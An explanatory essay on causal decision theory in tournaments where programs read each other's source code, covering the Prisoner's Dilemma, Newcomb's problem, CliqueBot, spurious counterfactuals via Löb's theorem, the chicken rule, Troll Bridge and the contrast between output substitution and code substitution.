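# Causal decision theory and replacing an agent's own source code with hypothetical programs

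## Programs that read each other's source code

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by what the act would cause, holding fixed whatever it does not cause. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s with human choosers in mind. In the 1980s game theorists began to study games in which a player is a computer program and its opponent has a copy of its source code. The opponent may be able to predict the program's choice and respond to it, which makes it unclear what the program should hold fixed when it compares its options.

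Two programs, X and Y, play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each chooses once between cooperating and defecting. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Y runs on a faster computer than X. It reads X's code, predicts X's move and makes the same move. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard 1988) calls this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT. If X's code leads it to defect, Y defects too, and each gets 1. Whether X would have done better to cooperate depends on whether Y's move is held fixed. If it is, X would have cooperated with a defector and got 0. But Y defected only because of the code it read. If it had read a program that cooperates, Y would have cooperated too, and each would have got 2.

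### The tournament

Howard imagined a tournament of masked players who cannot recognise individual opponents but receive each opponent's program as data. He took the idea from the game theorist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (integers that encode a whole text) written on their foreheads. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that Binmore still considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

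*Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis* (orthonormal, 2012), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives fuller rules. Each programmer submits one program, which plays other programs one at a time in games the programmers do not know beforehand. Both programs receive the opponent's code and the code of the game, and each then picks one of its options. Each has its own source of randomness, keeps no memory between rounds and cannot rewrite itself. A submitted program X may meet other programmers' entries, very simple test programs, a program that predicts X's choice, or an exact copy of X. A programmer collects only what the original entry wins, and the original cannot tell itself from a copy.

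Under the rule about copies, the twin's winnings are worth nothing to X's programmer, so they give X no reason to cooperate. Howard made the same distinction using relatives who share genes. If each player valued the other's payoff as much as their own, mutual cooperation would be worth 4 to each, mutual defection 2, and one player cooperating while the other defects 3. Cooperating would then be better whatever the other player did, and the game would no longer be a dilemma.

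Write X(Y) for the output of X when it reads Y, leaving the game's code out of the notation, and Y(X) for the output of Y when it reads X. The payoff to X is

U(X(Y), Y(X)).

U depends only on the two outputs, so how a program is written doesn't directly affect the payoff. But Y(X) can depend on every character of X, and people disagree about whether a problem is still fair when it does. One reader of orthonormal's post objected that access to source code turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a different, larger game. That is true for the programmers, who choose among whole programs and whose stable choices game theorists call program equilibria, but X still chooses between just two outputs when it runs.

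### Two games

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs given above, which are also Howard's. X's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| X defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The other game adapts a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left it empty if it expected two-boxing. In the tournament, the predictor is a program, P, that reads X's code and outputs a prediction. Smaller sums don't change the problem, so the transparent box contains 1 and the opaque box contains 100 or nothing. The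 table shows X's payoff.

| | P predicts one-boxing | P predicts two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| X one-boxes | 100 | 0 |
| X two-boxes | 101 | 1 |

To make P an ordinary player, orthonormal gives it a reward exactly when its prediction matches X's choice. P is then another opponent Y, and the same formulas apply to both games.

In both tables, the lower row beats the upper row by exactly 1 in each column, but the other player's move is worth 2 to X in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and separately David Lewis, observed that a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike is a Newcomb problem for each of them.

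### Equilibrium, dominance and two decision theories

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly randomised, such that neither player would do better by switching alone. The only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. In Newcomb's problem, with P rewarded for accuracy, the only equilibrium is two-boxing together with a prediction of two-boxing, which gives X a payoff of 1. Playing an equilibrium strategy is a sensible fallback for a program that can't learn anything about its opponent, since in the Prisoner's Dilemma it never ends up as the lone cooperator. It can also miss a chance to exploit a predictable opponent. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, but Paper is the better choice against a program that always plays Rock.

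One option strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Defecting dominates cooperating, and two-boxing dominates one-boxing. Howard considered dominance the most powerful argument for defecting, ahead of the equilibrium argument and the fact that a defector is sure of at least 1. But dominance reasoning can fail, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A student argues that she should not study because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Her mistake is to treat passing as fixed when studying makes it more likely. A dominance argument therefore works only if the columns of the table are independent of the rows. The two main decision theories disagree about what kind of independence is required, as Schwarz explains in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

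CDT requires causal independence. In Lewis's version, the agent spreads its probability over hypotheses K about how the things it cares about depend causally on its acts, and values an act a at

EU(a) = Σ P(K) · U(K and a),

where P(K) does not vary with a. Suppose X's act has no causal influence on Y's, and let q be the probability that Y cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting 3q + (1 − q), which is 2q + 1. In Newcomb's problem, with q the probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth 100q and two-boxing 100q + 1. The margin is 1 at every value of q, so CDT recommends defecting and two-boxing without needing an estimate of q. Schwarz supports the verdict by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both.

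Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state given the act, so it values an act more if the act is evidence of a good state. Let p be the probability that the other player's move matches X's, whichever move X makes. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 3 − 2p, so cooperating is better when p exceeds 0.75. If p is instead the probability that a predictor is right, one-boxing is worth 100p and two-boxing 101 − 100p, so one-boxing is better when p exceeds 0.505. With a predictor that is right 95% of the time, one-boxing is worth 95 and two-boxing 6. Supporters of one-boxing cite results like this, in which nearly everyone who takes one box leaves rich.

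The standard objection to evidential decision theory is that it confuses signs with causes. Schwarz considers a person who enjoys smoking and believes that it does not cause cancer, but that one gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. If her probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not, the evidential theory values smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2 on his figures. It therefore recommends giving up a pleasure she believes is harmless. An earlier post by orthonormal, *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer*, had described a CDT agent as one that assumes everybody else's simultaneous decisions would stay the same. A commenter replied that the theories disagree even when nobody else is involved, and the smoker's case is an example.

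### Conditioning and intervening

The two theories rely on different ways of supposing that something happened. Conditioning on an event means treating it as news and revising every belief it bears on. Intervening on an event means changing it directly in a model of the world, cutting its links to its own causes and recomputing only its effects. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* illustrates the difference with President Kennedy's assassination. Someone who learns that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy will conclude that somebody else did. But someone who believes that Oswald acted alone, and asks what would have happened if Oswald had not fired, will conclude that nobody would have shot Kennedy.

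The essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* describes a procedure that starts from a causal graph with a node for the action and a node for the payoff. For each available action *a*, the agent replaces the contents of the action node with a function that always returns *a*, then computes the expected payoff. The essay applies this to a decision about surgery, in which the patient's destiny is good or bad with equal probability. Having the surgery pays $90 or $0, and declining it pays $100 or $10. The expected payoffs are $45 and $55, so the procedure returns "no". Destiny has the same odds in both calculations because it is upstream of the action, so replacing the contents of the action node doesn't affect it.

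In a game between programs, X's source code causes X's output, and the graph has an extra path from that code to Y's output because Y reads it. Intervening on X's output does not change this path.

### How a program can contain its own text

X often has to reason about Y(X), so it needs a way to refer to itself. Programmers do this with quining, a technique that uses one piece of text twice, first as instructions and then as data. This avoids storing a complete copy of the program inside itself, which would have to contain a further copy, and so on.

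Howard gives a version in plain English. The algorithm consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions tell the reader to check that a proposed text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. Only the algorithm itself passes this check. His BASIC program does the same in 37 lines. The first eighteen are instructions, the next eighteen hold those instructions as data, and the last ends the program. The program runs through the data twice, comparing the opponent's text first with the bare instructions and then with the instructions marked as data. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this kind of self-reference is possible in general for computable functions, and the diagonal lemma does so for formulas of arithmetic.

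### Constant programs and CliqueBot

The simplest programs are constant programs, whose output doesn't depend on their input. The constant program A_a always outputs the action a. The Prisoner's Dilemma has two, CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. Newcomb's problem also has two, one that always one-boxes and one that always two-boxes.

CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues gave it that name in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*; Howard had earlier called it MIRROR. As his paper was going to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had independently found the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Suppose five copies of DefectBot and five of CliqueBot enter a tournament in which each program plays every other once. Each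 DefectBot scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot scores 2 against each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 against each DefectBot, for a total of 13.

Howard saw this as a precise form of an argument Anatol Rapoport made in 1966. Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same answer, so the choice is between 2 each and 1 each. CliqueBot only compares the text of the two programs, so it doesn't need to assume that the players are rational. It is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

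CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so one extra space in a line of code is enough to make two versions defect against each other. LaVictoire and colleagues note that McAfee's version, a formula of recursion theory, and Howard's, in BASIC, would have defected against each other. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which would let otherwise different programs cooperate. A programmer could also supply a list of acceptable partners, but would have to anticipate each of them. The important point for comparing decision theories is that CliqueBot responds to how a program is written. It defects even against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, whereas an accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem treats any two programs that make the same choice alike.

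### What one program can prove about another

To respond to its opponent's behaviour, program X must find out what Y(X) is. The obvious method is to run Y on X. If Y also runs X on Y, each simulation starts another and neither program ever produces an output, so Howard's rules limit running time. A faster program can then predict a slower one, but for every program there is a still faster one that can predict it.

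A program can instead use an inference module, which tries to prove facts about other programs. A good module always returns "true", "false" or "unknown" and is never wrong, whereas a sloppy one may run forever. Even a good module must sometimes return "unknown". For example, a program could run the module on its own code, defect if the module returns that it cooperates, and cooperate if the module returns that it defects. Either definite answer would be false, so a module that makes no errors has to return "unknown". Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem show that no improvement to the module can remove every such case. As orthonormal notes, two programs that are each trying to deduce the other's output may run into this problem even if nobody designed them to.

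A module can still predict many programs. CooperateBot is easy because its code contains a single instruction, and CliqueBot is easy because its behaviour follows from comparing texts. In practice a module can search all proofs up to some length N and then give up, as Barasz and colleagues describe. An opponent that acts on what it can prove is harder to predict, because the module may have to show that some proof does not exist. Peano Arithmetic, the usual axiom system for the whole numbers, proves that DefectBot defects against every X. It cannot prove that it contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, since that would prove its own consistency. A stronger system that adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an axiom can prove that no such proof exists. Using the module to predict X itself carries a separate risk, because a proof about X's output can help bring about that output.

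### Two substitutions

Suppose that X can work out what Y does when Y reads a given program. To rank its actions, X still needs a rule for what to assume about Y when considering each action a. There are two candidate rules.

Output substitution changes X's action in the calculation and leaves Y's action as it is against the real X. X chooses the a that maximises

U(a, Y(X)).

Code substitution gives Y a different program to read in place of X, namely the constant program A_a. X chooses the a that maximises

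U(a, Y(A_a)).

Both rules replace X with a function that returns *a* whatever its input. Output substitution makes this replacement only at X's output, so Y still reads X's original code. Under code substitution, Y reads the new function instead. The first rule is a way to work out what would happen if X output something else, and the second is a way to work out what Y would do if it read a different program. Researchers dispute which of these a program should act on, and whether the second concerns X's options at all. Y already has X's code by the time X chooses, and no output of X can change that code.

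## Why a program cannot simply assume its own output

Output substitution and code substitution both put something else in X's place at some point in the calculation. It would be simpler to leave X alone, suppose that it outputs a, and work out what follows. In *Decision Theories*, orthonormal calls this approach naive decision theory. It was an early candidate for updateless decision theory (UDT), in which a program looks for the complete rule from observations to actions that would do best. The procedure is as follows:

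1. For each action a, X tries to prove a statement of the form "if X outputs a, then U = u".
2. If X finds such a statement for every action, it outputs the action with the highest u.
3. If X fails to find one for some action, it plays a Nash equilibrium strategy.

X's inference module never returns a false answer, so the worst result would seem to be the equilibrium payoff.

### The 1-or-10 game

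The procedure can go wrong even without an opponent. Suppose a one-player game pays X 1 for outputting a and 10 for outputting b. X ought to reason like this:

1. If X outputs a, then U = 1.
2. If X outputs b, then U = 10.
3. So X outputs b.

Both conditionals follow from the code of the game. But X could also reason like this, without breaking any rule of logic:

1. X outputs a.
2. If X outputs a, then U = 1.
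3. If X outputs b, then U = 0.
4. So X outputs a.

The third line follows from the first. In standard logic, "if P then Q" means only that P is false or Q is true, so it is true whenever P is false. If X outputs a, then "X outputs b" is false, so "if X outputs b, then U = 0" is true, and it would still be true with 10 or a million in place of 0. X compares 1 with 0 and outputs a, which makes the first line true.

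The conditional about b is a spurious counterfactual, meaning it is true only because X does not output b. X cannot prove a spurious counterfactual about the action it does output, because the "if" part of that conditional is true, so its payoff must be the real one.

One reader objected that a consistent prover should not prove that X outputs a while X is supposing that it outputs b, because the two contradict each other. But a supposition that contradicts a theorem implies every statement, which is how X derives U = 0. A program that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a related problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that if an agent is certain it will not do b, then b has probability 0, and calculating the expected payoff given b means dividing 0 by 0.

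### Löb's theorem

The bad chain starts with a proof that X outputs a, and it is not obvious how X could have one before it has decided. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, explains how. It applies to formal systems that include Peano Arithmetic. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P. With □P for "P is provable", this is

□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, even a trustworthy system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. Programs can use the theorem to cooperate, but in the 1-or-10 game it leads to a bad choice.

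In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. With the payoffs changed to 1 and 10, their program X spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if X outputs a, then U = x, and if X outputs b, then U = y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it outputs a; otherwise it outputs b. This looks safe because the natural values are x = 1 and y = 10. But let P be the statement "if X outputs a, then U = 1, and if X outputs b, then U = 0".

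1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then X's search turns up a proof in which x is greater than y, and X outputs a.
3. X gets 1, so the first half of P is true. X does not output b, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the code of X and of the game, so the formal system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. X finds a proof and outputs a.

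If the search is long enough, the program always takes the smaller payoff. A longer search doesn't help, because everything the program has proved is true.

This program needs a proof to output a but not to output b. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies a program that treats the actions more evenly, looking for a provable payoff for each and taking the action with the highest. The Löbian argument then works only if the program can prove enough about the order of its own search. For example, it must be able to prove that if there is a proof of "if X outputs b, then U = 0", the search will find one before any proof that b yields 10. Without some such condition, the program could prove by the same argument that it outputs b, and the system would be inconsistent.

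### Malicious modules and malicious games

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out the problem, and other forum members asked for a precise example. Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), gave one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The game pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The program checks a proof from a separate inference module, Q. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the program takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem by other means.

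Q searches all possible proofs for a proof that the program gets 5 if it outputs 1 and at most 5 if it doesn't. If this statement is provable, Q will find the proof and the program will output 1, which makes the statement true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable. Q therefore finds a proof, and the program takes 5 when it could have had 10.

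Every proof Q supplies is valid. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov traced the danger to Q's selectiveness, since an ordinary search would accept a natural proof about the payoffs, while Q skips such proofs until it finds the spurious one. cousin_it added that a programmer could build a module like this by accident. If the game runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10, a natural proof that taking the 10 is better has to cover that calculation. The spurious proof can ignore it because the program never reaches that part of the game. A module that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious proof first.

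In a tournament with public source code, rivals might be able to exploit this. *Decision Theories* warns that someone might write Y so that X proves spurious counterfactuals about every move except the one that suits Y. The post also credits the forum member gRR with proving that a malicious game can mislead a program with a good inference module.

gRR's game, posted under cousin_it's article, itself searches for a proof that the program outputs 1, using Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If it finds one, it pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. If it doesn't, it pays 10 for action 2 and 0 for anything else. gRR argues from Löb's theorem that the program outputs 1. But one step of the derivation assumes that when action 1 passes the program's test for being best, no other action can pass it too. cousin_it questioned this step, and it is invalid. If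 the program outputs 1 and gets 5, then "if it outputs 2, it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5" is also true, because the program does not output 2. gRR had already withdrawn earlier versions, so the claim about malicious games is less secure than the claim about malicious modules. Demski and Garrabrant's example needs neither, since its game is simple and its search has no preference for spurious proofs.

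### Simple repairs

Forbidding X to use "X outputs a" as a step in a proof does not solve the problem, because a formula about whole numbers can encode the same fact without mentioning X. X could prove this formula without recognising what it encodes, and no program can recognise every such encoding of its own inference module.

X could also prove statements of the form "if X outputs a, then Y outputs y" and look up the payoff in the table, rather than proving things about U directly. orthonormal could not see how Y would exploit such a program in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. However, X would have to assume the table is correct, because deducing it from the game's code would bring back the original problem. Spurious counterfactuals about Y also remain possible and could lead X to two-box in Newcomb's problem or defect against a copy of itself.

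Searching short proofs first works in the plain 1-or-10 game, where the natural proofs are very short. It stops working if somebody makes the game harder to analyse while keeping the payoffs the same. Demski and Garrabrant note that the natural proofs then get longer while the spurious ones hardly change.

Demski and Garrabrant disagree with the suggestion that the problem is unrealistic because hardware can fail and no program can be certain of its output. They reply that an uncertain program may judge an action by the kind of failure that would lead to it. They imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left. A program could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. But when someone is reading the program's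 code, a random act can have different results from a regular habit. For example, a program applying to be a security guard might get away with one unpredictable theft, but an interviewer who could see a policy of stealing in its code would not hire it.

### Doing the opposite

Nesov proposed a stronger fix. Before X considers payoffs, it tries to prove, for each action, that it will not take that action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes the action. People on the forum called this "playing chicken with the universe", and the rule became known as the chicken rule.

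In the 1-or-10 game, suppose X could prove that outputting b yields 0. X can also prove from the game's code that outputting b yields 10, and together these imply that X does not output b. The chicken rule would then make X output b, so the proof system would have proved something false. This can't happen if the system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. X therefore finds only the natural payoffs and outputs b.

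One reader found the rule alarming because a president who proved that he would not press the nuclear button would have to press it. He could never prove this in a sound proof system, but he could in an inconsistent one.

Checking for proofs of any length requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement has a proof. *A model of UDT without proof limits* describes a version that needs no oracle. X searches until it finds a payoff for every action and notes the length L of the longest proof it used. It then applies the chicken rule to all proofs shorter than 10^L. If one of the payoffs is spurious, the natural proof will usually fall within that limit and expose it. The protection fails when the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the natural one.

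Benson-Tilsen shows that the even-handed program's choice, when it has an oracle, depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it checks first for each action. In the 1-or-10 game, a program that first checks whether a pays 1 and whether b pays 0 will output a, while one that starts with the highest possible payoff for every action will output b. Starting with the highest payoff has the same effect as the chicken rule, because any action the program could prove it would not take would appear to have that payoff. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best action if the designer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible.

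The drawback of this rule is that the program deliberately undermines its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether a program that can edit its own code would keep the rule. Searching from the best payoff down can also give wrong answers about other programs. *A different angle on UDT* considers an agent that always chooses the worst of three options. When the search is used to find the best option for this agent, it returns whichever of the other two it tries first. Because the agent provably takes neither, it is also provable that if the agent takes either one, it gets the top payoff.

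### Troll Bridge

The main objection to the chicken rule comes from *Troll Bridge*, in which Abram Demski presents results by Sam Eisenstat. A program can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10 if it crosses safely, or go through a stream, for a payoff of 0. If the program crosses and Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. The program takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, using a procedure that gets the 1-or-10 game right.

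Suppose the program can prove that crossing leads to −10 but crosses anyway. It crosses only if it has proved that crossing leads to 10 or to 0. Peano Arithmetic has then proved two different payoffs for something the program actually does, which makes Peano Arithmetic inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. So if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is therefore provable, and the program goes through the stream.

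Demski objects to the program's certainty that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the decision itself, because a program that relies on proofs cannot prove its own logic consistent. He compares the program's reasoning to the smoking example used against evidential decision theory. In both cases, the agent avoids an act because the act would be a sign of something wrong inside it.

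The program also decides wrongly in a version with probabilities. It crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, stays off the bridge if it assigns probability 0 to staying off, and otherwise maximises its expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the program crosses because of the probability-0 rule. Suppose again that crossing provably leads to −10. The program would then never cross to maximise its payoff, so it could cross only because of that rule, and the bridge would explode. By Löb's theorem, it is again provable that crossing leads to −10, without the supposition. The program refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion, although it could have crossed safely and collected 10.

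One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because a program that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski answered that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane. A player who starts by assuming that only a mad person would make the move may avoid it for no other reason. Demski's answer seems right, and it applies equally to the original problem and the version with probabilities. The version with probabilities is more contrived, however, because the payoff depends on why the program crosses as well as on whether it does. In the original, the payoff depends only on the program's output and a fact about arithmetic.

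Demski calls the result a catch-22. A program with the chicken rule can still derive absurd predictions, but removing the rule brings back spurious proofs, which are far more common than troll bridges. He suggests that solving this may require a full theory of logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions that a fixed program returns an output other than the one it logically must.

### Statements that do not depend on the choice

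All of these repairs keep X's real code in the statement "if X outputs b, then U = u" and are meant to control which versions X can prove. X could instead use a statement such as "the constant program A_b gets 10 in this game", which is true whatever X outputs. A sound module never proves "A_b gets 0", because that is false whatever X outputs. Löb's theorem can't be used to prove it either, because X would not make it true by acting on it.

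*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* applies this idea to Demski and Garrabrant's example. The post rewrites the game as a function of whichever agent plays it. To evaluate a choice, X proves what happens to a modified agent that makes that choice in the current situation and otherwise behaves as before. One reader replied that this is essentially the intervention used in causal decision theory.

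The method requires X to know where it appears in the game. There are many ways to rewrite a game as a function of the agent, as a commenter notes under *A model of UDT without proof limits*. If the game contains both X and a differently written program that always does the same thing, a rewrite may replace only one of them. X could then defect against its own equivalent. Benson-Tilsen accepts that evaluating other programs in X's place would give correct payoffs when only the output matters, but uses only statements about X's own output because the aim is to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

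X should base its choice on statements whose truth does not depend on the output it is choosing. In a game against an opponent Y, these include the payoffs U(a, y) and facts about what Y does when it reads A_a. It is less clear whether Y(X) depends on X's output, because Y may have worked out its move by predicting X's.

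## Causal decision theory: changing the output and nothing else

When Y chooses its move by predicting X's, it would seem that Y's move would differ if X's output did. Causal decision theory ignores this connection because X's output does not cause Y's move. If X follows the theory, it computes Y's move against the real X, holds that move fixed and varies only its own action. This is output substitution, and in 2012 orthonormal wrote it as a program for the tournament.

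### The program

X receives the code of the game and the code of Y, and then takes these steps:

1. For each pair of actions x and y, X writes x in place of its own output and y in place of Y's output in the game's code, and works out what both players get. This gives X the payoff table.
2. X tries to deduce Y(X), the output of Y when Y reads X's real code.
3. If it succeeds, X outputs the action a that maximises U(a, Y(X)).
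4. If it fails, X plays a Nash equilibrium strategy from the table.

The first step replaces the conditionals that misled the naive program in *Decision Theories*. In the 1-or-10 game, X substitutes b for its output in the game's code instead of trying to prove what follows if it outputs b. The result is 10 whatever X actually does.

Against CooperateBot, X deduces that Y cooperates, so it defects to get 3 instead of 2. X also defects against TAT-FOR-TAT, the faster program that predicts X's move and copies it. Defecting pays 3 instead of 2 if X deduces that Y cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if X deduces that Y defects. If X deduces neither, defecting is the only equilibrium strategy. Y predicts this and defects too, so each gets 1.

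### Self-fulfilling predictions

The second step still contains a circle, because Y may base its output on X's code. orthonormal argues that this circle is harmless because the inference module is never wrong. If X deduces a move for Y, Y makes that move, so the payoffs X compares are the real payoffs against it.

That rules out spurious payoffs, but a prediction can still make itself true. Suppose both players get 1 if both go left, 2 if both go right, and nothing if they differ. Y runs X and copies its move. X looks first for a proof that Y goes left, then for a proof that Y goes right. If there is a proof that Y goes left, X finds it and goes left, and Y copies X. So if "Y goes left" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable. If X's search is long enough, both players go left and get 1. Going left is the best reply to a player who goes left, so X makes no error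 about the payoffs. But the order of its search leads it to the worse of two equilibria, and with the opposite order both players would get 2.

### How far the program is safe from exploitation

The program does as well as possible in what orthonormal calls one-player games, where Y's output does not depend on X's code and X can deduce it. It also does well in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. For games in general, orthonormal offers a weaker guarantee. Let V be the payoff to Y, and let (x\*, y\*) be the Nash equilibrium that pays X the least. Then either

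U(X(Y), Y(X)) ≥ U(x\*, y\*) or V(X(Y), Y(X)) ≤ V(x\*, y\*).

Y cannot profit by pushing X below its worst equilibrium payoff. This guarantee assumes that X's module is never wrong and that Y is a real attempt to maximise V. It doesn't cover an opponent that gives X a good result only if X is provably a causal decision theorist, because such an opponent responds to something other than the outputs.

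The guarantee holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem, where X always takes the dominant action and so gets at least 1. It does not hold in every game, as this one shows:

| | Y plays left | Y plays right |
|---|---|---|
| X plays top | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| X plays bottom | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |

Left gives Y more than right in both rows, so the only equilibrium is top and left, with 2 for each player. But suppose Y's programmer submits a program that always plays right. X deduces this and plays bottom, which gives it 1 instead of 0. X therefore gets less than its equilibrium payoff of 2, while Y's programmer gets 3. A firm can gain in the same way by committing to high production before its rival chooses.

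Even where the guarantee holds, the worst equilibrium may be very bad. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a researcher who has the source code of a program that trades shares. The researcher can release a virus that will cost them both at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day, and will release it only if the program is almost certain to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a program that follows causal decision theory pays. The researcher can see this in the code and releases the virus. A program that refused to pay would never have faced the demand. Neither side would gain by switching alone, so releasing the virus and paying form an equilibrium, and the guarantee does not rule out this loss.

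Oesterheld and Conitzer construct a sale in which a causal decision theorist loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her prediction is right 75% of the time. She has filled at least one box, so a buyer who treats the contents as fixed must think that some box has at least an even chance of containing $3. The buyer therefore values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But the box the buyer takes is full only a quarter of the time, so the average loss is 25 cents.

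orthonormal's program would avoid this loss, because the tournament gives each program its own source of randomness. If X can deduce which box is full, it buys that one. If it can't, it falls back on the equilibrium strategy of picking a box at random, which gains at least 50 cents on average. The seller can profit only from a buyer whose choice she can predict better than chance.

orthonormal also mentions a more stubborn version of the program, which takes the best reply to Y only if that pays more than X's default equilibrium. Suppose a game has one equilibrium that pays X 2 and another that pays it 1, and any mismatch pays nothing. The ordinary program settles for 1 if it deduces that Y will insist on the second equilibrium. The stubborn program refuses, which may lead an opponent that reads its code to give way. Against a constant program that always insists, it gets nothing.

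### Intervening on the action

The third step of the program corresponds to an intervention on X's action. Soares and Fallenstein define causal decision theory with computer scientist Judea Pearl's calculus of interventions, in which the agent's action is a single node in a causal graph.

Soares and Fallenstein object that nobody has said how to draw such a graph for a real machine, whose action results from many transistors. A model that treats the action as a single node may leave out, for example, that some actions take more computation and could overheat the machine. This matters much less in the tournament, where the game runs X once and the payoffs depend only on what X returns.

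The game's code, simplified, has three lines:

x = X(Y)
y = Y(X)
payoff to X = U(x, y)

X appears in the first line because the game runs it, and in the second because Y reads it. The procedure in Nate Soares's essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* replaces the action node with a function that always returns a, which in this game is the constant program A_a. With A_a in the first line, x becomes a. The second line doesn't change, so y is still Y(X), and the payoff is U(a, Y(X)).

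Causal decision theory can therefore also be described as inserting a constant program, but only where X acts and never where Y reads. (Code substitution puts A_a in both lines.)

If Y moved second, saw what X had done and still copied it, the second line would be y = Y(x), and changing the first line would also change y. Cooperating would then yield 2 and defecting 1, so a causal decision theorist would cooperate. Similarly, a causal decision theorist would take only the opaque box if the predictor waited until after the choice to fill it. In a discussion of the program, orthonormal wrote that causal decision theory accounts for an act's influence on those who can see its effects, but not on those who can only predict it.

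The probabilistic version of the theory gives the same result. In Fusco's formulation, states that are causally independent of an act keep their probability when the agent supposes it performs the act. If the states are Y's possible moves and X has deduced which one Y makes, that move has probability 1. The expected utility of an action a is then U(a, Y(X)), which is the quantity the program maximises.

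### Playing against a copy

Soares and Fallenstein apply causal decision theory to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is identical. Intervening on one agent's action does not affect the other's, so each agent assigns a fixed probability p to the other cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, just as against a stranger. Both agents defect and get 1 each.

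orthonormal's program doesn't need to estimate p. Its rules make it defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma whatever it deduces about Y, and a strong enough module can prove this from the code. The copy runs the same code, so p is 0, and X compares 0 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. Two copies of a program that cooperates would have got 2 each.

Soares illustrates the case with a trade of tokens between a person and their clone. Each holds a token worth $100 to its holder and $200 to the other. If both give their tokens, each gets $200, and if both keep them, each gets $100. If p is the probability that the other player gives, giving is worth 200p dollars and keeping is worth 200p + 100. A causal decision theorist therefore keeps the token, as does the clone, and ends up with $100. One player sits in a red room and the other in a green one, which might lead them to choose differently. To avoid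 this, Soares suggests imagining a deterministic program that cannot tell red from green.

The opponent need not be an exact copy of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein consider one that makes the same move as the agent 90% of the time. Agents who cooperate with it average a payoff of 1.8, and agents who defect average 1.2. The causal calculation still favours defecting by 1, because it assigns the opponent the same probability of cooperating whichever move the agent makes.

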